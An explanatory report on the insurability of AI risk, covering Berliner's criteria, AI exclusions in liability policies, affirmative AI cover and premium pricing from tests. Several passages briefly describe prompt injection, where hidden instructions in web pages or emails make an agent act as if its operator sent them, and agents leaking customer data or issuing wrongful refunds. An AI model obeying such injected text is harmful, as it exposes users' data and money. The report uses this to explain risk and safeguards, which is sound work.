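# The insurability of AI risk and the pricing of AI safeguards

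## What makes a risk insurable?

AI insurance covers losses caused by AI systems. For example, a chatbot may defame someone, an automated assistant may make a payment it shouldn't have, or a delivery robot may knock over a pedestrian. Companies that build and use these systems want to transfer part of this risk to insurers for a fixed price. Insurers are deciding which losses to cover, what to charge, and which precautions to require. A risk is insurable if an insurer can cover it at a premium that keeps the insurer solvent and that customers will pay. Insurability is a matter of degree, because an insurer may be able to cover a risk only up to $5 million, or for hospitals but not for banks.

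Insurers normally judge a risk from past claims. Lior (2022) suggests in *Insuring AI* that they may not have enough experience with AI to do this. An insurer with few past claims to study has to look more closely at the measures meant to prevent losses. It can infer a good deal about next year's claims from some of these measures and very little from others.

### How a policy works

The customer pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses over a set period, usually a year. The premium starts from the expected loss, which is how often a loss happens multiplied by its average cost. A shop with a 2% chance each year of a fire that costs $50,000 has an expected loss of $1,000 a year.

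An insurer that charged exactly $1,000 would, in the long run, collect enough to cover claims but have nothing left to pay its staff. It therefore adds a loading to cover expenses, profit, uncertainty and the cost of the capital it holds for bad years. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides the uncertainty into process risk, which is the ordinary fluctuation of losses around their average, and parameter risk, which is the chance that the insurer got the average wrong. The difference matters a great deal for a new technology. Selling more fire policies smooths out the good and bad years, but it doesn't help an insurer who believes the chance of fire is 2% when it is really 4%.

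Two terms in the contract divide the loss between the parties. The deductible is the part the customer pays first, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the shop's policy has a $5,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit, then after a $50,000 fire the owner pays the first $5,000, the insurer pays $40,000, and the owner pays the remaining $5,000. The insurer's expected loss on the policy falls from $1,000 to $800.

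Insurers buy insurance too, from reinsurers. A reinsurer might agree to cover an insurer's losses above $10 million from a single event. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, points out that this lets small insurers compete for large risks. The risk still exists, though, and each further transfer costs money. At some point the added safety is no longer worth the cost.

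First-party cover pays for the customer's own losses, such as a shop's burnt stock. Liability cover pays what the customer owes to other people and the cost of defending the claim. Biener and colleagues show the same division in cyber insurance, where first-party cover pays for lost profits and restoring data after an attack, while liability cover covers claims by people whose data leaked. Unlike fire cover, liability cover depends on liability rules because, as Lior notes, a business that no court would hold responsible has little reason to buy it.

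### Why pooling makes losses predictable

In any year the shopkeeper loses either nothing or $50,000, never the $1,000 average. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from their average, is $50,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or $7,000, for one shop, which is seven times the expected loss. For an insurer covering *n* such shops whose fires are independent, the expected total loss grows in proportion to *n*, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of *n*, so the standard deviation is 7/√*n* times the expected total.

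| Policies | Expected fires a year | Standard deviation, in fires | Deviation relative to expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 700% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 140 | 0.7% |

This directly affects the price. An insurer with 10,000 of these policies needs about $1,150 per policy, in premiums and reserves combined, to cover its claims in 98 or 99 years out of 100. An insurer with 100 policies needs about $2,500 per policy for similar confidence, even though each shop is no more likely to burn.

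Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, called this the insurance company's paradox, because the company becomes more stable as it takes on more uncertainty. A new policy helps whenever it lowers the insurer's expected fluctuation relative to its premium income, even if the new risk doesn't resemble the old ones. People understood this in practice long before they had the statistics, and Berliner cites a passage of the Talmud about donkey drivers on caravan who insured one another. But the arithmetic above holds only if the fires are independent, and a single cause that strikes many policyholders at once removes much of the benefit.

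### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Pooling also relies on two assumptions that can fail: that the insurer knows roughly whom it is insuring, and that customers don't change their behavior once insured.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose half the adults in a town need $100 of dental treatment a year and the other half need $500. An insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart must charge at least $300 to cover its costs. At that price, people with good teeth drop out, and the average cost of those who stay rises to $500. The insurer raises its price to match, which leaves people with good teeth without any insurance worth buying.

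Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A person who insures a phone against breakage may stop using a case. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says the size of the problem depends mainly on the policy limit, since a customer with more cover has less of their own money at stake. Trout lists four ways insurers limit moral hazard: leaving the customer a share of each loss, charging riskier customers more, monitoring behaviour, and making certain precautions a condition of cover. All but the first require the insurer to observe something about the customer, which costs money.

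### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Berliner published *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, a book whose criteria researchers still use to examine new kinds of insurance. They fall into three groups. The first five are actuarial, meaning that they concern the statistics of the losses. The next two concern the market, and the last two concern society. In the form that Biener and colleagues use, and that the Geneva Association (2020), an insurance research body, explains at more length in a study of pandemic cover, they are:

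1. Randomness of loss. Losses must be accidental and independent of one another, and the insurer must be able to estimate their probability with reasonable confidence.
2. Maximum possible loss. The insurer must be able to survive the worst single event.
3. Average loss per event. The typical claim must be moderate in size.
4. Loss exposure. There must be enough policyholders, and enough losses among them, for the insurer to calculate probabilities and for good and bad results to offset each other.
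5. Information asymmetry. Adverse selection and moral hazard must be mild, or the insurer must be able to contain them through its contracts and its choice of customers.
6. Insurance premium. The price must cover the insurer's costs, including the cost of capital, and customers must be able to afford it.
7. Cover limits. The limits that the insurer imposes must leave the customer with enough protection to justify buying the policy.
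8. Public policy. The cover must fit society's values. A policy that rewarded crime would fail here.
9. Legal restrictions. The law must allow the insurer to sell the cover, and it should be stable enough for the insurer to know what it has promised.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes eight criteria to Berliner, omitting legal restrictions, and condenses them into six of its own. Nine is the better count, because *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) attributes nine to Berliner's 1982 book and notes where its own wording differs from the book's.

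The modern list differs slightly from Berliner's. His sixth criterion was a sufficient return on the insurer's capital, whereas Biener and Eling require that the premium recover costs and stay affordable. His fourth was a high expected frequency of losses. Biener and Eling instead require a large pool of policyholders, arguing that very frequent losses are often bad candidates for insurance because the paperwork costs more than the cover is worth. The two versions of the fourth criterion can give opposite answers for AI. A company whose chatbot makes thousands of costly mistakes a year easily meets Berliner's version, but an insurer with only thirty such companies on its books would struggle to meet Biener and Eling's.

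Meeting one criterion can also make another harder to meet, as happened in cyber insurance. Biener and colleagues extracted 994 cyber incidents from a database of publicly reported business losses between 1971 and 2009. The median loss was $1.9 million and the mean was $40.5 million. One loss of $13.3 billion, at the Bank of China, accounts for about a third of the total. It was a money-laundering case in which employees had manipulated the bank's internal controls. Not everyone would call that a cyber incident, so the mean depends heavily on how the term is defined. A policy limit helps with the second criterion by capping what the insurer pays for such extreme losses. At $50 million, a typical maximum at the time, a policy would have covered 92% of the incidents in full. But insurers who were unsure of the average loss also set high deductibles and low limits, which made the seventh criterion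 harder to meet because the resulting policies were of little value to risk managers.

Losses with the same cause can differ in insurability. The Geneva Association found that pandemic deaths are insurable while pandemic business interruption, the profit a company loses when it has to close, largely is not. Insurers could model the deaths because they have long records of how many extra people die in epidemics. They could not model the closures, which depended on government decisions for which there was no historical record. The insurability of AI risk may also vary by type of loss, although the Geneva Association (2025) considers maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry particular problems for insuring generative AI as a whole.

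The list is more useful as a guide to analysis than as a literal test in which failing one criterion makes a risk uninsurable. Berliner later took this approach in a 1985 article, quoted in the 2020 study. He wrote that the limits of insurability "cannot be defined, but only analysed", and recommended going through the criteria like a checklist, one insurer at a time. Most of the criteria contain a word such as "moderate", "manageable" or "acceptable", so a deductible or better data can change whether a risk meets them.

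### The insurer's appetite

It makes sense to apply the checklist to one insurer at a time because insurers differ. A $10 million claim would take a fifth of the capital of an insurer with $50 million, but only 0.2% of the capital of one with $5 billion. The larger insurer can manage that maximum possible loss, but it is a serious threat to the smaller one unless it can find a reinsurer. The Geneva Association's pandemic study adds strategy and risk aversion to the factors that decide whether an insurer makes an offer. Insurers call their resulting willingness to take on a risk their appetite. Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*, a study of natural disasters, likewise says that insurers supply cover only against risks that they themselves view as insurable.

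Insurers' willingness to cover a risk can change quickly. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Northridge earthquake in 1994 and the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, insurers offered less cover and charged more for it. They did so partly because a disaster is evidence about how likely and how costly disasters are, and presumably also because large claims use up the capital that an insurer needs for new policies. Insurers can therefore withdraw from a risk that has not become worse, so an AI company that loses its cover cannot conclude from this alone that its systems have become more dangerous.

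### AI systems and their safeguards

Many commercial AI products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many companies use. A company typically adds its own instructions and documents to a model that another company trained. An AI agent uses such a model to take actions, such as sending emails or making payments, as well as to write text.

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads, such as a web page or an email. The AI then follows them as if they came from its operator. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that exposed users to this attack even if they didn't click on anything.

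Suppose an online retailer has an AI customer-service agent that handles 10 million conversations a year and can issue refunds. The agent occasionally fails in a harmful way. It might refund a purchase that never took place, which is a first-party loss, or give one customer's address to another, which may lead to a liability claim. A harmful failure costs $2,000 on average (all figures here are invented). The retailer's expected annual loss is 10 million × $2,000 × the failure rate, which is $20,000 if one conversation in a million ends in a harmful failure and $2 million if one in 10,000 does.

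The retailer can respond by instructing the agent never to refund more than $200 without a receipt, or by choosing a model whose developer has trained it to resist manipulation. It can also install a text-based safety filter, a program that reads the agent's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. These are all behavioural safeguards, measures meant to make an AI system behave acceptably. They work to the extent that the model follows its training and instructions, or that the filter classifies text correctly.

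An enforced limit is a restriction that hardware, access controls or a payment system imposes from outside the model, whatever the model outputs. For example, the retailer's payment system could refuse to release more than $20,000 of refunds in a day. Even if an attacker took complete control of the agent's conversation, the retailer could lose at most $7.3 million a year through refunds, provided that the payment system itself was secure. The limit would not prevent addresses from being leaked. Enforced limits that rely on a physical device, such as a chip that proves which software a computer is running, are called hardware-anchored guarantees.

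A performance guarantee is a contract that pays out when an AI system's measured results fall below an agreed level. It does not stop the system from making errors. For example, the company that sold the retailer its agent might guarantee no more than one wrong refund per 10,000 conversations, backed by an insurer. If a quarter-end audit found three per 10,000, the insurer would pay the agreed sum. Both sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a wrong refund and who counts them. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, under the name aiSure.

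## Which AI losses are insured today, and which are excluded?

Few businesses have bought cover like Munich Re's. When an AI system harms somebody, the company that used it will usually claim on a general liability, cyber or professional policy it already holds. As of late 2026, some insurers have not changed the wording of these policies, so it is uncertain whether they cover AI losses. Others have added AI exclusions. A smaller group sells affirmative AI coverage, which expressly names AI losses.

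### Silent AI coverage

A policy that neither names nor excludes AI may still pay for AI losses, which insurers call silent AI coverage. National Law Review's *Client Alert* gives the example of a cyber policy that pays for a data breach involving an AI tool. The insurer never decided to take on that risk and probably never charged for it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Another broker, Aon, estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026.

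Insurers had the same trouble with "silent cyber". In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread to companies around the world, and some of them claimed under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, then told its members to state in their property policies whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. Cyber insurance later became a separate product. Leung and colleagues think AI is following this precedent closely and suggest that regulators set similar disclosure standards for AI.

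AI is a harder case, though, because it can play several roles in a loss. If an architect uses a chatbot to draft the specification for a balcony that later collapses, the AI might be the cause of the loss, a tool the architect misused, or irrelevant. The architect's professional policy covers mistakes in professional services, but as the National Law Review points out, an insurer may argue that relying on a chatbot's answer isn't an exercise of professional judgment. Lawyers who advise policyholders are more confident about coverage. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that traditional policies should cover many AI losses. For example, product liability insurance should cover a self-driving car accident, and employment practices insurance should cover discrimination by a hiring tool.

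### What the new exclusions remove

Most American businesses hold a commercial general liability policy. Coverage A of the standard policy pays when the business injures someone or damages their property. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some violations of privacy. Much of the wording comes from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk.

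In January 2026 three new ISO endorsements took effect. An endorsement is a page that changes the terms of a policy, and these three are optional, so each insurer decides whether to use them. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists what they take away when a loss arises out of generative AI:

| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
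| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods already sold or work already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

A business with CG 40 48 on its policy would be covered if its chatbot's bad advice injured a customer, but not if the chatbot defamed one. With CG 40 47, it would not be covered in either case. If its AI assistant paid the wrong supplier, the loss would be uninsured with or without these forms, because general liability insurance doesn't cover the policyholder's own money.

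It is less clear whether the exclusions apply when a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian. CG 40 48, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-learning model that can "create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code, and CG 40 47 uses the same definition. An insurer could say that a steering command is a response. The robot's owner could reply that the definition is meant for chatbots and image generators. Verisk told Independent Agent that it had based the definition on existing ones from government and insurance regulators, but The Insurer (2025) reported that it appeared to be original. If it is original, a court will have little earlier law to help interpret it.

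The words "arising out of" could also be read broadly. Leung and colleagues count only three of the 55 AI threats they study as excluded by CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, because the public wording directly supports only those, but they expect the forms to exclude more in practice. Courts have not yet settled how broadly the exclusions apply.

The ISO forms do not exclude losses from older kinds of AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. Joseph Lam of Verisk told The Insurer that customers saw unique risks in generative AI. Verisk is now considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents, according to the Hindustan Times.

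W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went much further with what the trade press calls an absolute exclusion. The wording, quoted in Independent Agent, removes cover when anyone at all develops, deploys or uses AI, whether the AI's role is "actual or alleged", so it isn't limited to generative AI or to AI that the policyholder uses. Leung and colleagues list it as an exclusion for errors and omissions cover (which pays for professional mistakes), directors and officers cover (which protects executives who are sued over how they ran the company) and fiduciary cover.

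An accountant with this exclusion might lose cover because a client's bank had used AI in the transaction. CSIS adds that the insurer can invoke the exclusion if a claimant merely alleges AI involvement, however weakly. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another insurer's exclusion that applies only to generative AI that "the insured" uses, so this accountant would still be covered. But it broadly excludes any claim "in any way involving" that use.

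If courts read Berkley's wording literally, it would remove much of the value of a professional policy, because someone in almost every office probably uses AI. Courts may read it more narrowly, since American courts generally resolve ambiguous exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. But Berkley's wording is more sweeping than ambiguous, so a policyholder would be unwise to rely on that rule.

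### How far the exclusions have spread

US insurers file new policy wording with state regulators. In April 2026, The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests to exclude AI losses. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force by August. Rosanes found no product from an admitted (state-licensed) insurer to replace the lost cover.

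These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer files the same form in many states, so one decision can produce dozens of records. Approval also only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo and sells replacement cover, predicted before the forms took effect that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. That looks too high, given that in October 2026 both AIG and Chubb still only had the option.

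Some businesses have lost cover and may not have noticed, because the endorsement that removes it can arrive among other renewal papers. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) interviews Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers. Kenneally says that most companies have not bought an AI policy, and that many have lost AI cover anyway. Insurers can also keep AI losses in a policy but cap them with a sublimit, a lower limit for one kind of loss. A $10 million cyber policy with a $250,000 sublimit for AI would pay at most $250,000 for AI losses, which is little help after a serious one.

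The strongest resistance has come from Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In a letter to leading insurers the same month, the head of Marsh's brokerage arm called AI exclusions a "backward step" and said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. An insurer that fears losing those clients may decide not to use its approved exclusion.

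### Policies that name AI losses

Four companies show the range of affirmative cover. Munich Re backs its policies with its own capital. The other three are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while insurers (here mostly members of Lloyd's) supply the money to pay claims.

| Seller | Start | What it covers | Largest limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | Losses when an AI model makes errors or performs worse than agreed | $50 million |
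| Armilla | April 2025 | Legal costs and damages when an AI model underperforms, including false statements and some regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | Harm from AI agents, including false statements, copyright infringement and data leaks | $50 million |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Claims by others over financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement, injury, property damage or data disclosure | Not above $50 million, CSIS's ceiling for specialty AI cover |

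These products differ in what they cover, what they require and whom they insure. Munich Re's can pay a customer for its own loss even if nobody sues. Armilla's and Testudo's pay when someone else makes a claim against the customer. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own safety standard. Testudo targets companies that use a vendor's AI, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. Before its launch, it said it would not yet insure the vendors themselves, or developers who customize a foundation model, because ordinary technology errors and omissions policies already covered them.

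Established insurers are adding AI cover to older policies too. In October 2024, AXA XL introduced an endorsement to its cyber policy for clients' own generative AI projects. It covers tampering with training data, negligent failure to get permission to use material, and liability under the EU's AI Act. HSB, a subsidiary of Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026, and in June CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines. A company that uses AI in ordinary ways can buy a few million dollars of affirmative cover.

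### Limits and liabilities

These limits are tiny compared with the liabilities that foundation model developers could face. Specialist insurers told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers may be accumulating liabilities in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion liability. However, specialist insurers have an interest in making the gap look large, and these are potential liabilities, which could be far bigger than the expected loss.

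Developers' past payments are firmer evidence of a gap in cover. Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion, 30 times the largest limit in the table. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is at most a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. Lewin-Smith says that the largest developers could afford billions of dollars of cover and are willing to buy it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

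Developers can still use the small policies on offer to reassure regulators and investors. According to the Hindustan Times article, insurers sell them to the major AI companies partly for this purpose, since a policy is evidence that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to cover some of it.

A business that uses a developer's model can't count on recovering its losses from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. If a retailer pays $200,000 a year for a model that leaks customer data and causes a $2 million loss, it can recover at most a tenth of that loss. Copyright claims are the main exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect customers against them. The retailer depends on its own insurance for claims of injury, defamation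 or discrimination.

### Which policy would pay?

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a 2025 study by the Geneva Association, contains a table adapted from Aon that shows how eight types of insurance policy treat 14 kinds of AI loss. Cover is available in 10 of the 112 combinations and limited in 19. In the other 83, the policy excludes the loss unless the customer buys an addition. CSIS counts 13 combinations as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded, and interprets the table as showing where insurers are retreating from AI.

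That is a misreading as well as a miscount, because many of the exclusions have nothing to do with AI. An employment practices policy, for example, doesn't cover patent infringement by a human either. It is more useful to count the kinds of loss for which a business with the right set of policies would have any cover. At least one type of policy offers full or limited cover for 11 of the 14 kinds. The exceptions are market manipulation, autonomous weapons and the loss of financial assets, though a crime policy, which isn't among the eight types, might cover the last.

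Coverage depends heavily on the kind of harm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger CAD 812 because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The passenger had lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy would have been unlikely to cover the claim even without the CG 40 47 exclusion. An errors and omissions policy might cover it, as might Testudo's policy, which covers financial loss from misstatements in AI output.

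The airline would have paid such a small sum itself, because it falls below any normal deductible. But a chatbot can repeat a mistake, and if it had misled 10,000 passengers in the same way, the cost would have been about CAD 8.1 million. With a deductible of CAD 25,000 per claim, the insurer would owe almost the whole amount if the policy's wording on related claims treated the 10,000 complaints as one claim, and nothing if it treated them separately.

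In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company sued Google for defamation in 2025 over an AI-generated search summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. CSIS lists the case's $110 million among the losses that generative AI has produced, but that is the amount Wolf River demanded. Media liability insurance is best suited to such a claim, since it is the only type in Aon's table that offers full cover for defamation. General liability insurance offers limited cover, and its standard form already excludes most defamation claims against internet search companies. If the chatbot of an ordinary business, such as a roofing firm, had made the same false statement, Coverage B might well have paid. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would now remove that cover, while CG 35 08 would not affect it.

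The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in 2024 when criminals used a deepfake of its chief financial officer on a video call to persuade an employee in Hong Kong to transfer the money. The loss came from criminals' use of AI, not from a malfunction in a system Arup had deployed. Such a loss can fall under two policies. The cyber insurer Coalition sells an endorsement that covers the cost of responding to a deepfake, such as investigating it, but recovering the stolen money depends on the victim's crime policy. Leung and colleagues report that insurers have not settled whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under crime policies.

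### A map of 55 threats

Leung and colleagues surveyed the market by comparing 55 AI threats, drawn mostly from security researchers' catalogs, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 are affirmative products, six are older types of policy and six are exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

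Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 (about two-thirds) had no public position. Of the 461 that did, 243 (52.7%) were coded as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded.

The study codes what insurers state in public and has no data on claims paid. When a product page named hallucination, meaning false statements that an AI presents as fact, the coders marked it as affirmative even though the contract might remove that cover, so Leung and colleagues treat their affirmative count as an upper bound. The choice of products also raises the count, since more than half of the 26 are affirmative by design. Each product counts the same however many customers it has, so just over half of the coded positions can be affirmative even though Aon puts more than 90% of covered AI risk in the silent category.

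The study sorts the threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Affirmatively insured | Hallucination, copyright infringement, data leaks, model drift (performance that declines as conditions move away from the training data) |
| Silent | Employees' use of unapproved AI tools; attacks that run up a company's AI bill |
| Actively excluded | Many of the same losses, when they fall under older policies with new exclusions |
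| Outside conventional private insurance | Agents with a dangerous combination of permissions; lying to investors about AI; failure of a foundation model that many customers share |

The third tier reflects insurers' choices more than the nature of the losses, since a company can often buy cover from one insurer for what another excludes. The fourth tier contains different kinds of problems. An agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out is open to data theft by prompt injection, and its owner should remove one of those abilities before seeking insurance. Lying to investors is deliberate, and liability insurance has never covered deliberate wrongdoing. Only the shared model is a new problem for insurers, because its failure could lead many customers to claim at once.

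Insurance coverage also matches reported harm poorly. A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmatively cover model drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Some of this mismatch may arise because certain losses are rarely made public. A deepfake theft makes the news, but a model that slowly gets worse at sorting invoices does not, even if it costs its owner a lot of money.

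### What businesses want, and how generative AI scores

For the Geneva Association's study *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) also measured demand. In February 2025, they surveyed 600 people with a say in their company's insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% on top of their company's current insurance costs to get it.

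The answers are stated intentions, and every respondent's company already used generative AI. The Geneva Association calls the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advises caution. The differences between respondents are probably more reliable than the totals. Over 70% of medium-to-large firms would pay the extra 10%, compared with less than 40% of the smallest. Interest was highest in the United States and China. It was also higher among heavy users of generative AI and firms that had suffered severe failures, which is consistent with adverse selection.

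More than 60% of medium-to-large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI. In early 2025 many may have been right, because a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI can still cover losses from it, which is known as silent coverage. Firms whose insurers have since added an AI exclusion would no longer have that coverage.

On the supply side, Jia and colleagues scored generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria, using green for minimal challenges, yellow for some challenges and red for a violation of insurability under traditional models. CSIS reports the result as three reds, five yellows and one green. The three reds it describes match the problems that Jia and colleagues single out: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. But the list of key judgments in the same CSIS study contradicts this, replacing average loss with loss frequency and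 putting the other six criteria at risk, leaving none green. Jia and colleagues' findings don't support this second version, since they expect losses to become frequent enough for insurers in the medium term.

CSIS also makes the result sound firmer than it is by writing that generative AI "fails outright" on three criteria. Jia and colleagues call their scoring subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion. They score generative AI as one category, even though a tool that summarizes meetings and one that suggests diagnoses pose very different risks.

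Leung and colleagues, who score individual threats, reach a more favorable conclusion. In their table, hallucination meets all six criteria, including a bounded maximum loss and an affordable premium. Part of their argument is that several insurers already quote a price for it, but those prices may turn out to be wrong, as often happens in the early years of a new market. They also count the loss as bounded because the contract caps it, but any risk would pass that test if the limit were low enough.

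## How do insurers set a price when there are few AI claims?

Insurers that sell affirmative AI cover have to quote premiums before they have seen many claims, and public records don't help them much. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that deploy AI barely appear in those cases, although many of the new policies are meant for them.

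With few AI claims to study, insurers use whatever other data they have. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve, Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks before it insures a system, and Testudo relies on litigation records. But most of the market doesn't measure AI risk. A technology company can buy an ordinary professional policy with an AI endorsement, and the insurer sets the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Two software companies of the same size might pay the same premium even if one sells a tool that summarizes meetings and the other sells an agent that moves money.

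### The pricing formula

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, set out how an insurer could do better. Their coauthors include staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers, and Trout's employer, AIUC, sells policies based on the kind of testing that they recommend. They propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

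Severity, probability and exposure multiply to give the expected loss. The other terms adjust it and add a profit.

Severity is the average cost of a failure. Insurers estimate it mostly from their own claims, because public incident databases rarely give costs in dollars. They can also use the costs of similar human errors. A chatbot that copies a copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so, and the same is true of data breaches, defamation and bad financial advice. For the worst losses, Trout and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

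Insurers normally use claims to estimate the probability of failure, measured as the number of failures per unit of use. Until there are enough AI claims, they can instead use a performance evaluation, which runs the system through simulated versions of its normal work and counts the failures.

Exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually estimate it from company size and revenue, but these can't distinguish a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarize documents from one that runs many customer-service agents. In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch propose charging for each decision the AI makes or each call to the model. Trout and colleagues want model providers to supply the usage figures, much as a device in a van reports its mileage to a motor insurer. Charging by use would stop light users from subsidizing heavy ones. Insurers would still need to choose the unit carefully,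 since a conversation about opening hours carries less risk than one that ends in a refund.

The system specification term adjusts the price for how the AI is built and what it is allowed to do. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that autonomy should be one of the main factors, because it affects both how often claims occur and how much they cost. A model that drafts refund emails for a person to approve is a smaller risk than the same model with access to the payment system. The broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Safeguards belong in this term too, and a customer with stronger ones should pay less.

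The sector term adjusts for where the agent is used. An agent in financial services can trigger regulatory penalties and market losses that the same agent would not cause in a shop's stockroom. Trout and colleagues give the direction of this adjustment but no figures, so the underwriter has to choose a number. The accumulation loading, which covers the chance that one cause produces claims from many customers at once, is the most uncertain term.

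The formula divides expected losses by one minus the profit margin so that the insurer keeps the intended share of the premium. With a 10% margin, expected losses of $90 require a premium of $100. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the insurer has to include them in the margin.

The formula is schematic, and an insurer that multiplied the terms mechanically could count the same thing twice. If it tests an agent with all its safeguards switched on and finds few failures, the low probability already reflects those safeguards, and a further discount under system specification would make the premium too low. Red teaming finds something close to the worst plausible loss, while the severity term is an average loss, so red-teaming results are more useful for setting the policy limit and deciding how much capital to hold.

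### Tests in place of claims

A performance evaluation imitates ordinary customers, so it can estimate how often failures will happen. But it may never reach the rare conversation in which the agent hands over the whole customer database, which is the kind of failure a red team looks for. A red team's success rate, however, can't be used as the failure rate in ordinary use. If red teamers extract a customer's address in 40 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean 40% of ordinary conversations will leak one, because few customers are trying to get one.

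Trout and colleagues see two advantages of tests over claims data, besides insurers being able to run them now. Each test applies to one system, whereas industry-wide claims average over systems that may share a foundation model but have very different instructions and safeguards. Tests also measure the current version of a system. By the paper's estimate, the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so claims from two years ago would come from much weaker systems. Insurers already often underwrite AI policies using simulations of how likely errors are, according to the Hindustan Times article.

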